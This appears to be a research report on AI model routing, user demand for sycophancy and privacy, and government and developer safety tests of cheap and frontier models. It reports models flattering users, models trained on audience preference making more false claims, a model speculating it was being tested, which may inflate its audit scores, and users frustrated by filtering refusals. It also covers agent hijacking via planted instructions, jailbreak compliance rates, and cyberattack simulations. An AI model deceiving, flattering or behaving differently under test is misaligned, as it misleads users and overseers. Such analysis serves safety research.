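The rise in reasoning use mostly reflects a change in the default. Few free users had chosen a reasoning model themselves, and many more used one when software chose it for them. The rise is therefore weak evidence about which answers they would have preferred. Some of the rise among Plus subscribers may have come from people selecting the new Thinking mode.

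The reported fall in daily use is more relevant, but it is weak evidence. It comes from one source, without a published figure. The router also arrived at the same time as a new model with a different conversational style, so some people may have left because they missed GPT-4o. Even those who left because of the delay may not have been giving up quality, since many everyday questions get an equally good answer without the wait.

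The most likely explanation is that many free users will not wait for a better answer when they cannot easily tell that it is better. OpenAI's decisions fit this explanation, but OpenAI also pays for every free answer, so it has an obvious reason to favor it. A stronger test would randomly assign users to the fast or slow system, then measure how many came back and how often the answers they received were wrong.

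### What a router optimizes

Companies usually want the cheapest model that "clears the quality bar" (The Next Web, *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest*, 2026). How this affects safety depends on what counts as quality.

Suppose two models each solve 95% of a company's tasks. Model A costs $0.010 per request and helps with 10% of harmful requests. Model B costs $0.011 and helps with 1%. A router that compares only cost and task scores will send everything to A to save a tenth of a cent per request. If each model had previously handled half the requests, the share of harmful requests that get help would rise from 5.5% to 10%. A company choosing by hand might not have switched for such a small saving.

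If B's safeguards cause it to refuse some legitimate requests by mistake, each refusal lowers its task score, and the router sends even more work to A.

Average scores can also hide serious failures. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that is right 99% of the time but always wrong on one type of question about drug interactions. A company that requires 99% accuracy on average could send every request to this model. The researchers suggest setting a separate minimum accuracy for each important type of request, or always using the frontier model where the company considers it essential.

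#### Adding safety to the target

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built a router that takes safety into account. For each request, it predicts how useful each model's answer would be, U, and how secure it would be, S. Security here includes refusing harmful requests, protecting private information and resisting malicious instructions. The router also estimates the probability, w, that security is what matters for this request. It then scores each model as

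(1 − w)U + wS

and subtracts a penalty for cost.

For example, suppose model A scores 0.9 for usefulness and 0.4 for security, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.9. For a cooking question with w = 0.05, A has the higher combined score, 0.875 to 0.615. For a request to write malware with w = 0.9, B has the higher combined score, 0.87 to 0.45.

The researchers tested the router with 12 open-weight models and 12 limits on answer length. They measured how much of the gap between random and perfect choice each router closed across a range of costs.

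| Requests | Safety-aware router | Best other router |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, familiar sources | 53% | 49% |
| Security, familiar sources | 72% | 39% |
| Ordinary, new sources | 50% | 38% |
| Security, new sources | 47% | 20% |

Adding security to the target did not make the router worse at ordinary work. It also did not have to cost much, because a safe reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal. One coding model was most secure when its answers were limited to 120 tokens, though its usefulness kept improving up to about 4,000 tokens.

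The router recognized 99.6% of security-sensitive requests from sources it had trained on but only 74% from new sources, and it treated the rest as ordinary work. This is a serious weakness because people looking for harmful help can keep changing how they ask.

A further reason for caution is that a safety router may add little when it has only two models to choose from. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared a router with a simpler policy of finding the single model that was safest on some types of harmful request and using it for everything. On types of request not used to set up either policy, the harm rate with 44 models available was 8.2% for the router and 11.3% for the single model. With only two models available, the rates were 22.3% and 23.0%, and the router chose the same model as the simpler policy in 91% of cases.

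Choosing one very safe model can increase refusals of harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused them 1.62 times as often as the typical model. But for a company with only a few models, removing the unsafe ones from the router's list may achieve most of what a safety-aware router would.

Routing helps less with agents because some dangers appear after the router has chosen a model. An agent might open a web page that contains hidden instructions to steal data. On one test of such attacks, Bhatti and Vaddina found that even a perfect router that picked one model at the start would reduce harm by at most two percentage points.

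### Routing for safety

#### ChatGPT and people in distress

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Its tests had found that reasoning models, which were slower and more expensive, followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

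Some GPT-4o users objected when OpenAI began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to these "strong reactions" by explaining that ChatGPT switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and would tell users which model was active when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore receive a reply from another model and would not be told unless they asked.

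On October 3, OpenAI reported that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, and it began sending them to Instant instead. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that retraining the default model had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

OpenAI first gave more of the work to the safer model, then switched to training the cheaper model to behave similarly. In the terms of the Price equation, the first approach is selection and the second is transmission. Transmission was better for speed and cost. It also gave people in distress some protection when OpenAI stopped automatic reasoning for free users in December, although the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own tests.

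#### Claude Fable 5 and dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, routed in the opposite direction, passing flagged requests to a less capable model, as the later Fable 5.2 also did. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 without safeguards was as good at hacking as Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from the public in April. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is safer because it is less able to help with dangerous tasks.

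Anthropic originally treated requests about building frontier AI models differently. According to the system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would answer these itself but less effectively, and users would not be able to see the restriction. Researchers complained, and Anthropic changed the policy within days. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 and that business customers' software would receive a reason.

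Visible switching matters to companies that compare models because they cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake when the restriction is hidden. A company's router might then rate Fable 5 poorly on the task and send similar work to a competitor with fewer safeguards.

Users can turn automatic switching off, but a flagged request then stops the conversation until they edit the request or choose a weaker model. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude has written anything, including those flagged for biology. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it charges only in the categories where false alarms are rarest.

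Falling back to a weaker model protects the public only while that model is too weak to help an attacker much. As cheap models improve, Anthropic will have to add stronger safeguards to the fallback model or refuse the request. Attackers can also avoid Anthropic's filters by running an open-weight model.

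## Experiments on what users prefer and pay for

The launch of ChatGPT's router changed several things at once. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a single trait by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ only in that trait. Several recent experiments do this for sycophancy, which both Hendrycks and Cowen expected consumers to reward.

### Would users choose a more sycophantic chatbot?

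For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026. Each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30 that other researchers had assembled. In one, participants divided $3 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they forecast the stock market, worked out a tax bill or chose how much to put into a shared fund. Many of the decisions affected participants' earnings.

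Each decision went as follows:

1. The participant read the problem and said which way they were leaning, such as toward giving the stranger a substantial amount.
2. On about a third of the decisions, the participant went straight to the final choice. On the rest, they first chatted for up to four minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.
3. The participant made the final choice and, if there had been a chat, rated the chatbot.

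The chatbot had two versions. The standard version had instructions that imitated ChatGPT's style. The more sycophantic version had the same instructions plus a line encouraging it to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Even the standard version was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. The figure for the more sycophantic version was 77%.

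The standard chatbot nevertheless moved people away from their initial leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart in their choices. The standard chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic version left it roughly unchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

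The likely explanation is that a flattering adviser can still pass on useful information. On problems with a correct answer, people were more accurate after talking to the standard chatbot. The gap also narrowed more among people who used AI at least once a week, so people may have learned to discount some of the flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested three ways market pressure could still make AI advice worse: developers could supply more sycophancy, users could demand more of it, or people could turn to AI mainly for the decisions it distorts.

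#### Supply

They sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the arguments in the replies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot, and all 102 were less sycophantic than the enhanced version. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024. The estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

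This is good evidence that developers have not been making models steadily more sycophantic, at least for this kind of advice. It is weaker evidence about selection by users, because a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with hundreds of millions of users. If people moved from balanced models to flattering ones, the average user would encounter more sycophancy even if the trend across models stayed flat. The measure is also rough, because the researchers counted the 27% of replies that contained no arguments either way as evenly balanced.

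#### Demand

Participants rated how useful and enjoyable each chat was, from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these requests for 1% of participants, so each answer had a small chance of taking effect.

| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
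| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The falls in usefulness and enjoyment are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on reuse is weaker, since the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of about three points to no change. On every measure, participants responded roughly three times as strongly to the newer model as to the extra sycophancy. A developer trying to win these users would have done better to improve its model than to make it more flattering.

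#### Selection

After stating their leaning, participants said whether they would rather chat about the current decision or save the chat for a later one. They did not favor the decisions where the chatbot did least to narrow the gap. They wanted help more with complex problems and problems with a correct answer, and less with moral ones. Because choosing a chat now meant giving one up later, the test shows which decisions people bring to AI but not how often they use it.

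The main weakness of all this evidence is the choice of problems. People working out a tax bill have good reason to want a correct answer and little need for comfort, but they may want something different when they ask whether they owe a friend an apology. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy could do more damage where people's identities are at stake.

### Advice about personal conflicts

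Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this more personal kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict from their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

All participants talked to GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". These instructions appear in an earlier preprint of the same name (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

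People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects on judgment in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Reddit users had judged the person in each conflict to be in the wrong. Willingness to make amends was 21% to 28% lower after a sycophantic reply, compared with 10% in the live chats. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

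Some participants learned that an AI had written the reply, and others were led to believe that a person had. The first group trusted the writer less, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much. This is some evidence against the idea that people automatically correct for flattery when they know its source.

Cowen argues that consumers buy what pleases them, but that does not protect the person who was owed an apology, who had no say in which chatbot the user consulted. The harm in the live chats is uncertain, though, because the researchers measured intentions rather than actual apologies. They also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

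### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the more validating chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that they slightly preferred the less validating one. But the two studies compared different things:

| Study | Less validating version | More validating version | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemned the user's actions | About as validating as commercial models | More validating |
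| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as validating as commercial models | More validating than any of 102 other models | Less validating, slightly |

Both results would follow if users like roughly the present level of validation, dislike open disapproval and gain nothing from extra flattery. The public backlash against an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic also fits this pattern.

A third experiment supports it too. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study in which Hall and Hart had 438 people each discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated them, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behavior. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were more eager to use it again, although those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more. People responded to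 the popular model much as they did to the validating chatbot.

None of these experiments shows exactly how much validation users like best. A developer that made its model more balanced would lose some users if they most like having 62% of a chatbot's arguments support them, as with the standard chatbot above, but would gain users if they most like 55%. Both possibilities fit the evidence because none of the experiments tested a chatbot that was only slightly less validating than today's. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. An experiment with five or six levels of validation, covering both personal conflicts and practical decisions, would be much more informative.

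Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chat with no chat at all, so the studies' other apparent disagreement, about whether ordinary chatbots do harm, may not be real. The half-point difference in willingness to repair a relationship could mean that the sycophantic chatbot discouraged apologies, that the critical one encouraged them, or both. If the critical chatbot caused the whole difference, people who consult an ordinary chatbot would be just as willing to apologize as people who consult nobody.

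Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, while Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not making it worse. Both can be right, because user preferences may be holding sycophancy at about its present level.

### Models trained to win an audience

Businesses also use models to write to other people, and then the reader's reaction determines whether the business profits. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, to win over simulated audiences. For sales, the training worked like this:

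1. The model wrote two pitches from a real product description.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o mini but with different personalities, read both pitches, commented on them and picked one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

They did the same with campaign messages based on politicians' biographies and with social media posts based on news articles. A different model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages against the original material for false claims and other problems.

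The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages with false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Preferred to untrained | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
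| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

These pairs differ from some in the paper's abstract, which combines audience gains from one training method with increases in deception from the other.

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in their campaign messages and encouraged unsafe behavior more often in their posts.

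The increases range from slight to large. Llama's product misrepresentations rose from 23 to about 26 per thousand pitches, while Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled.

It is less clear that the audiences rewarded deception. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by two-fifths while its sales barely changed, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training a small model on its own writing might make it less accurate regardless of which messages the audience picks. For these results, El and Zou compare their trained models only with the untrained ones, without a random control like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, so they cannot separate the audience's influence from the side effects of training.

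Simulated customers may also want different things from real ones. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. They did not do the same check for voters or social media users.

Neither the people nor the simulated customers bought anything. A real customer who discovers that the watch case is not silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and regulators can act against deceptive advertising. The experiment is therefore most relevant to messages whose readers never find out they were misled. In those cases, a business that picks the best-performing message may end up with a more deceptive model without asking for one.

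### What users would pay for privacy

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Jennifer Zou (2026) asked people to weigh features against money, which they don't have to do when they rate a chatbot. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each chose six times between two hypothetical plans and could reject both. The plans varied in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the provider used conversations to train its models, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

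Because these details varied at random, Zou could estimate how much each feature and each extra dollar affected people's choices. Dividing a feature's effect by the effect of one dollar gives the feature's value in dollars.

| What the plan offers | Value per month | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
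| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

For example, if a plan without human review cost $10 a month more than an otherwise identical plan, avoiding review would be worth $1.20 more than it cost, and slightly more than half of users would choose the more expensive plan. Users also valued avoiding human review more when tasks were more sensitive, from $9.45 for tasks that were not sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

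When people can easily see the differences between plans, most do not choose mainly on price. Price was the most common main reason for a choice, at 38%, but the other three features together accounted for 61%.

People would probably pay less in practice, because the plans were hypothetical. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou also left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the dollar values describe people who would accept one of the plans offered.

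Some people may not have acted on their concern because they did not know what their provider was doing. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing made more difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

A reputation for handling data responsibly also did not make Claude the most widely used assistant. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for only 7%. People who know Claude well enough to rank it may not be typical, and Zou cannot tell whether using an assistant creates trust or trust leads people to use it.

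### Would users pay to protect other people?

All three features in Zou's experiment protect the person who pays for the plan. Neither that experiment nor the others described here measured what users would pay for an assistant that is better at refusing to help a fraudster. Users may still value such protection, because a choice experiment can only put a price on the features it includes. But the $11.20 for avoiding human review gives no evidence about whether subscriptions could pay for safeguards against misuse.

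A survey of what users would pay for safeguards would need to distinguish safeguards on their own assistant from a rule covering every developer. A user might gladly pay $5 a month to keep all AI assistants from helping fraudsters, but nothing extra for safeguards on her own assistant, since a fraudster could simply use a different one. Asking only about her own plan would fail to capture her support for the rule, while asking only about the rule would overstate what any single developer could charge.

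The survey would also have to mention the inconvenience of safeguards. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 AI users in late 2025 and found that content filtering and made-up answers were their two most common frustrations. Of those who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% used at least two, so they could easily take a blocked request elsewhere. The respondents came mainly from technology forums, and less enthusiastic users may run into filters less often. But if a safeguard is worth $1 a month to a user and its mistaken refusals cost her $2, adding it reduces the amount she would pay for the product.

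### Traits that users cannot see

The experiments give reasonable evidence that users reward newer and more useful models, prefer validation to open disapproval, and value privacy when someone tells them about it. They do not show that users reward what is good for them, since Hall and Hart's participants preferred the chatbot they felt they had learned less from.

These experiments cannot show whether users reward traits they never notice. A model that writes subtly insecure code, behaves better during safety tests than in ordinary use, or would help somebody else commit fraud could get the same ratings as one without these faults. Customers could still spread such a fault by accident if it came with something they do notice, such as a lower price or fewer refusals, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' token-charging market.

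Researchers could test whether people care about a hidden fault by describing it before they choose, as Zou did with privacy. The result would show how much a trustworthy safety label might change people's choices, but not how they choose today, when most do not even know whether their assistant trains on their conversations.

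## Safety tests of cheaper and costlier models

Buyers cannot see how safe a model is, but this would matter less if cheap models were as safe as expensive ones. Government testers have compared Chinese models with American ones, and developers have compared their own small and large models.

### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The table shows what it measured in four evaluations, the last of which it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

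| Chinese models | Published | Safety tests | Cost compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None | Yes |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, refusals in biology and cybersecurity | No |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Refusals in cybersecurity | No |

Only the 2025 evaluation measured both safety and cost, so only it can show directly whether the cheaper model was less safe.

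#### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent will read. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

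CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports compliance rates of 95% to 100% across DeepSeek models and 5% to 12% across American models on requests such as phishing and malware.

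But one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1, DeepSeek's best, for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, which was in the American group that resisted most jailbreaks. If the 8% is a simple average of all four American models, GPT-5 mini complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one. A buyer who looked only at cost and performance would therefore have chosen the model that was harder to jailbreak.

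The evaluation had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Other testers therefore have good reason to repeat it, but the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

By spring 2026, the cost advantage had mostly shifted away from American models. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It was about as capable as GPT-5, which put it roughly eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token.

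DeepSeek's advantage depends on the kind of work:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text read | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text reread from a cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text written | $3.48 | $4.50 |

A short job in which the model reads 20,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 costs 3.8 cents with DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 2.0 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that reads the same 20,000 tokens, rereads 500,000 from the cache and writes 10,000 costs 7.7 cents with V4 Pro and 9.8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. The growth of agents therefore makes DeepSeek's prices more competitive.

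CAISI measured cost only on tasks that both models solved, excluding money spent on failed attempts. It did not test V4 Pro's safeguards in this evaluation, so the lower cost is not evidence that DeepSeek saved money on safety.

#### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, when it was probably the most capable open-weight model available. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found mixed safety results.

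CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2's refusals in cybersecurity depended on how the tester framed the request. It refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and described no malicious purpose, it never refused.

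GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

The comparison with American models partly reflects differences in filtering. CAISI tested the American models through their developers' cloud services, with the usual filters running. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, as a company that downloads the model might. Z.ai's own service could give different results, and a company such as Airbnb could add its own filters. But a criminal could remove the model's refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

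In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2 to analyze data from a hack by a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology. Leading American models had refused the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker (a Reuters report summarized in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026)). Hugging Face had the same problem as the vaccine researcher whose questions set off a safeguard. A model with fewer refusals helped a legitimate user in this case, but it could also help an attacker.

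Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was more capable. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage cyberattack simulations at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

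#### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI published it on July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on building attacks from 41 known flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

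In the test of 41 flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. The leading American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average, according to The Decoder's account of the assessment.

In the company simulation, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated company had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies mainly to small, badly protected networks.

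Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for the same tests, so the American figures measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

That difference can make the less capable model more dangerous. Suppose a frontier model could complete 60% of an attacker's tasks, but its safeguards block 95% of those, so it completes only 3%. An open-weight model that can complete 20% and blocks none of them is much more useful to the attacker. If he finds a reliable way around the frontier model's safeguards, the frontier model becomes the more dangerous one again.

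### Was it the price?

Chinese and American models differ in more than price. They come from different developers and countries, some are open-weight and others closed, and the American ones are usually more capable. Any of these differences could explain a gap in safety.

Open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's 2025 jailbreak results. OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open-weight, and it was in the American group that averaged 8%. On the same assumption as before, it complied with at most 32% of the jailbroken requests, so a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse.

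A developer's country is more clearly connected with censorship than with safety in general. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. A low price does not explain this gap, since the same model produced both results. Safeguards are less uniform across Chinese models. A Just Security commentary's description of them as "consistently weak" fits DeepSeek's 2025 models well, but GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and refused most openly malicious cybersecurity requests. The difference between the two developers' models suggests that training choices matter a lot, though GLM-5.2 is also newer and more capable.

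The evaluations are also poorly suited to a study of price, because CAISI concentrated on the most capable model from each developer. The Chinese models that handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter are cheaper Flash versions. A Flash model may have had the same safety training as the larger version but could still behave differently.

Safety tests of more cheap models would help, because safety results are scarcer than price and performance comparisons. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research center at West Point, points out that public leaderboards update within hours of a model's release. Developers mostly test safety in private, by their own standards, and have no obligation to publish the results. A router can therefore use a new model's price and performance scores on the day of its release, but may have no safety results to use.

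### Small and large models from the same developer

Comparing models from one company avoids most of these complications. The models share a developer, a country and usually training methods, and differ mainly in size, capability and price.

#### Claude Haiku 4.5

In October 2025, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model. According to launch text republished by CMSWire, it showed significantly less misaligned behavior than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which made it Anthropic's "safest model yet" by that measure.

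Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how Sonnet 4.5 audited Haiku 4.5 in 830 conversations. Sonnet 4.5 invented situations, played the users and the tools, and tried to draw out bad behavior. It then graded the transcripts for problems such as deceiving users, flattering them, helping with misuse or taking drastic action without permission.

Anthropic was more cautious in the system card than at the launch. In about 9% of the conversations, Haiku 4.5 openly speculated that it might be in a test, a somewhat higher rate than Sonnet 4.5's and more than three times Opus 4.1's. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score would overstate how well it behaves otherwise, so the comparison with Opus 4.1 is especially doubtful. Anthropic thought Haiku 4.5 was probably slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 but was "not confident" in such fine distinctions.

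Anthropic also examined the cheaper model, Haiku 4.5, less thoroughly. It used mostly automated methods and did not study the model's internal workings, because it wanted to focus that effort on frontier models. This policy makes sense if the most capable models pose the worst dangers, but it leaves less evidence about the safety of the models that may do the most work.

Other results in the system card went both ways:

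| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious coding requests | 69% | 67% |
| Helped with permitted security work | 89% | 98% |
| Resisted hijacking while operating a computer, without filters | 72% | 78% |
| Same test, with filters | 92% | 83% |
| Answered correctly when the text made the answer clear | 71% | 82% |

The last row comes from a social bias test in which the model must answer from the facts in a short passage rather than from a stereotype. Opus 4.1, the largest of the three models, got 91% right. When the passage did not contain the answer, all three correctly declined to guess at least 98% of the time. Haiku 4.5's weakness was in using the information it was given, which is more a reliability problem than a sign of bad intentions.

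With filters, the small model resisted hijacking better than the large one did. Because a filter can make up for a weaker model, buyers need to compare the products as sold.

#### Anthropic's 2026 models

Later Claude models did not repeat Haiku 4.5's result, but their alignment did not rise steadily with price either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, released in June, says that the model improved on its predecessor but was less aligned than the more capable recent Opus and Mythos models. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did better on its automated audit than both Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* says that Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, the general-release model in the Mythos class. The mid-priced model was therefore the best behaved by this measure. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned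 behavior but better than Sonnet 5.

Newer small models improved on older ones by much more than these differences between tiers. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026), which tested the models without the extra protections in its products.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Refused harmful tasks while operating a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% |
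| Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts at hijacking | 83.2% | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more harmful requests than Opus 5.5, but in coding the difference was only about two of the 61 requests. Haiku 5.5 was easier to hijack, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. Attackers succeeded in 24.4% of those cases, compared with 0.2% in coding.

The gap between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 is far larger than the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 also assisted with 98.9% of permitted security requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic did not get the extra refusals by making the model refuse security requests in general.

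For a buyer worried about hijacking, a model's age can matter more than its tier. Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model variants on a hijacking benchmark in October 2025. A year later, attackers succeeded against it in most cases on a newer benchmark. Many large companies in a16z's survey kept using older OpenAI models because those still worked well enough. Such a company can end up less protected than it would be with a newer model, without noticing any change in its results.

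Honesty tests looked for eight kinds of misleading behavior, including flattery and false claims to have finished a task, in about 4,100 simulated sessions. Opus 5.5 did better than the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 on most of the eight, but Sonnet 5.5 was better at sticking to what it believed when pressed to say otherwise.

#### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models

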